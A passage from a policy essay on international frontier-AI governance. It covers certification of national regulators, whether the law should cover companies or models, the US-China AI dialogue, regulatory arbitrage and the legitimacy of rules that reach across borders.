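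The plan borrows from several existing arrangements. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, assesses both a country's laws and whether its controls work in practice. It puts countries with weak controls on a grey or black list, which makes foreign banks wary of dealing with them. The United States runs a similar system for airlines on its own, through the Federal Aviation Administration. When the agency downgraded Mexico's safety rating in 2021, Mexican airlines couldn't add flights to the United States until it restored the rating more than two years later.

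International agreements often fail because each member would rather leave enforcement to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making bans on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. A member that kept trading with an uncertified country would lose its own certificate, so states would need to coordinate to evade enforcement but not to carry it out. However, one large market's departure could set off a cascade of others.

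The export ban looks workable, since states already license chip exports, but the import ban looks much harder to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a pump with help from an uncertified chatbot, and the company that sells the pump may not know either. Access to the model would be easier to control than goods made with its help.

Trager and colleagues also warn that international inspectors could learn a company's technical secrets and pass them to a rival state. Under the plan, national regulators would therefore supervise the leading developers. This would protect the secrets, but the American government would be checking American developers, and the organisation would mostly have to judge that government rather than the companies. The paper also points out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed that other states shouldn't get nuclear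 weapons, but are competing with one another over AI.

Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary of the proposal, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggests that a few major states could start without waiting for the rest. The original report called for a global summit to set milestones, with agreement on the organisation's structure within six months. Its co-author Harack restated the case in March 2024 in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*. More than three years after the first version, no such organisation exists, and no country faces a trade ban because its AI oversight is weak.

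### Should the law regulate companies or models?

All five measures need a definition of who has to obey. Most frontier laws base theirs on the computing power used to train a model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that this is a mistake and that laws should regulate large developers as companies, whatever models they are training. Its sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the last calendar year or plans to do so in the current one.

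Some argue that training compute has become a poor guide to risk. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was far smaller than o1 but outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. It almost certainly fell below the threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Models of this type also improve when given more time to work on a question, which doesn't count as training.

Counting the operations is difficult too. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a run that crashed, or let a model keep learning after release. Two states with the same threshold could count these cases differently, so a model might be a frontier model in one state and not in the other. Developers would have an incentive to choose the counting method that kept their models below the threshold.

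Some dangers come from how a company operates rather than from any particular model. A company might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or lose a secret training method to a foreign government. It might run hundreds of small models together, each below the regulatory threshold. Rules that apply to the company can cover these risks, and they can require reports at fixed intervals, so nobody has to decide what counts as a new model or a release.

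Regulating companies based on their spending would clearly limit jurisdiction shopping better than regulating models, because a company is harder to move than a model and has a budget, directors and a bank. A spending test would also cover start-ups that have billions from investors but no revenue, which existing laws can miss, and powerful models used only inside the company that developed them, which the EU's rules can miss.

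A developer might divide its spending among several firms to keep each below $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with only five to ten American firms near the frontier, a sham would be obvious. This is convincing for domestic firms, but a statute would also have to count the whole group's worldwide spending, or a developer could move its research budget to a foreign subsidiary. A regulator in California also can't easily audit the accounts of a developer in Beijing. Training compute is also hard to verify from outside, but outsiders can sometimes estimate it from a published model.

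Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the objection that if dangerous capabilities spread to cheap models, a test based on $1 billion of spending will miss the developers who make them. They admit that they have no very good answer beyond making hospitals, power grids and other critical systems more resistant to attack. They still think the largest developers would need special oversight then, which is probably right but doesn't help with the small ones.

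A mixed test therefore seems better than either alone. It could cover any developer that spends a certain amount or has trained a model above a certain size. California's SB 53 is already partly mixed, because a developer comes under the law through its model but many of the duties concern how the company manages risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan call a design of this kind a sensible intermediate step.

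### What governments have agreed so far

By late 2026 governments had no binding agreement on how to supervise frontier developers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that join it, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law and has no requirements specific to frontier models.

National rules have grown more alike in their subjects than in their design. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that almost all of the twenty jurisdictions address the same four functions in similar terms and draw on the same few international reference points, but they differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define what they regulate, and fifteen of those use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the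 model itself with a numerical threshold. A quarter of the laws and guidelines cover a single sector, such as finance or the courts.

The study treats these as different designs and doesn't rank them by strength. That is fair to the countries, but an organisation that certifies countries would have to decide which designs pass, and it would struggle to compare a numerical limit in Seoul with a guideline for judges elsewhere.

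The United States and China have started to talk about AI. Their negotiators discussed it during trade consultations in September, and *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. A few days later, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

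On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to use their dialogue to exchange good practice on testing advanced AI models before release and on keeping humans in command of the technology. The two presidents were to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen the following week. Bessent added that "our interests will not always coincide", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

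This would not stop a developer from looking for a permissive country. It doesn't require either government to license data centres or refuse chips to a third country. The incident channel would also not have helped Australia, which isn't part of it. But a worldwide standard could work only if the home states of nearly all frontier developers agreed to it, and shared testing methods would give them a basis for one. If American and Chinese officials tested for the same dangers in the same way, each side could at least judge whether the other's developers were meeting a common minimum.

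### The case for letting companies move

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, regards innovators' moves to places with more hospitable rules as a normal part of innovation. In a December 2016 post on the blog Technology Liberation Front, he called this "innovation arbitrage" and expected it to become more common, just as capital already moves. He expected some innovators to stay and openly disobey the rules instead. He thought the two groups could make many laws irrelevant without anyone repealing them.

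Governments make mistakes, and people who want a forbidden product seldom have much influence over the regulator, while established companies often do and may ask for rules that keep newcomers out. If innovators can leave, a government that forbids too much loses investment and jobs to one that doesn't, which gives it a reason to reconsider. South Korea loosened its rules on gene therapy research after some of its scientists had taken their work abroad.

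Self-driving cars provide evidence for both sides. In the month Thierer wrote, California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because Uber had refused to apply for a permit. Uber took the cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, and the governor suspended the company's tests. But Arizona's light rules also allowed Waymo, a more careful company, to open a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, nearly three years before California let it charge for such rides throughout San Francisco. By then, Californian officials could learn from Arizona's experience.

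Arizona was a useful experiment because the harm stayed local, everyone could see it and the governor could end it. Many differences between AI laws meet these conditions. For example, nobody knows whether 72 hours or 15 days is the better deadline for reporting an incident, but we might find out if different states try each for a few years. CFR's *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal* argues for accepting varied rules, partly because people will adopt AI for particular uses and not in one uniform way. But a country that allowed a developer to publish the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon would put other countries at risk too, and couldn't undo the release.

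People will try to get around even a good rule. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators expect circumvention and backlash from the start, review their rules regularly, and prepare to cope with the harm the rules don't prevent. For AI, that could mean protecting a hospital's computers as well as regulating the models that might attack them.

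### Who gets to govern whom?

A measure that works across borders gives one government power over people who can't vote it out. American companies complain about this when the EU is the regulator. *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* (2026), from the Washington think tank ITIF, argues that foreign fines and compliance costs fall on the companies that build frontier models and the cloud services democratic governments rely on. ITIF also says the EU's Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest online platforms, gives Chinese platforms an unearned advantage.

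The costs are real, but the example is weaker than it sounds, because the EU's first round of decisions under the Digital Markets Act covered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, as well as five American companies. The AI Act also applies to any Chinese developer that sells in Europe. The United States similarly applies its rules abroad when it tells a data centre in Malaysia which customers may rent its chips. A government that objects to foreign rules on its own companies will find it hard to explain why other countries should accept its export controls.

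Countries with no frontier developers have a stronger objection, because they face the same risks as everyone else but have no chips or large market to bargain with. They could also lose access to AI if an organisation run by richer states judged their regulator too small. To address this, the organisation Trager and colleagues propose would monitor companies for states that can't afford their own agency, and its board would include countries without frontier developers. They concede that a club of like-minded states would be quicker to set up, but say it would have less legitimacy with the countries it left out.

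Board seats may not give small countries enough influence, because the same proposal considers giving the most advanced AI states more say to persuade them to join. A small country could then receive help in meeting a standard but have little influence over its requirements. It might reasonably prefer an offer from a developer who wanted to run a data centre with little scrutiny.
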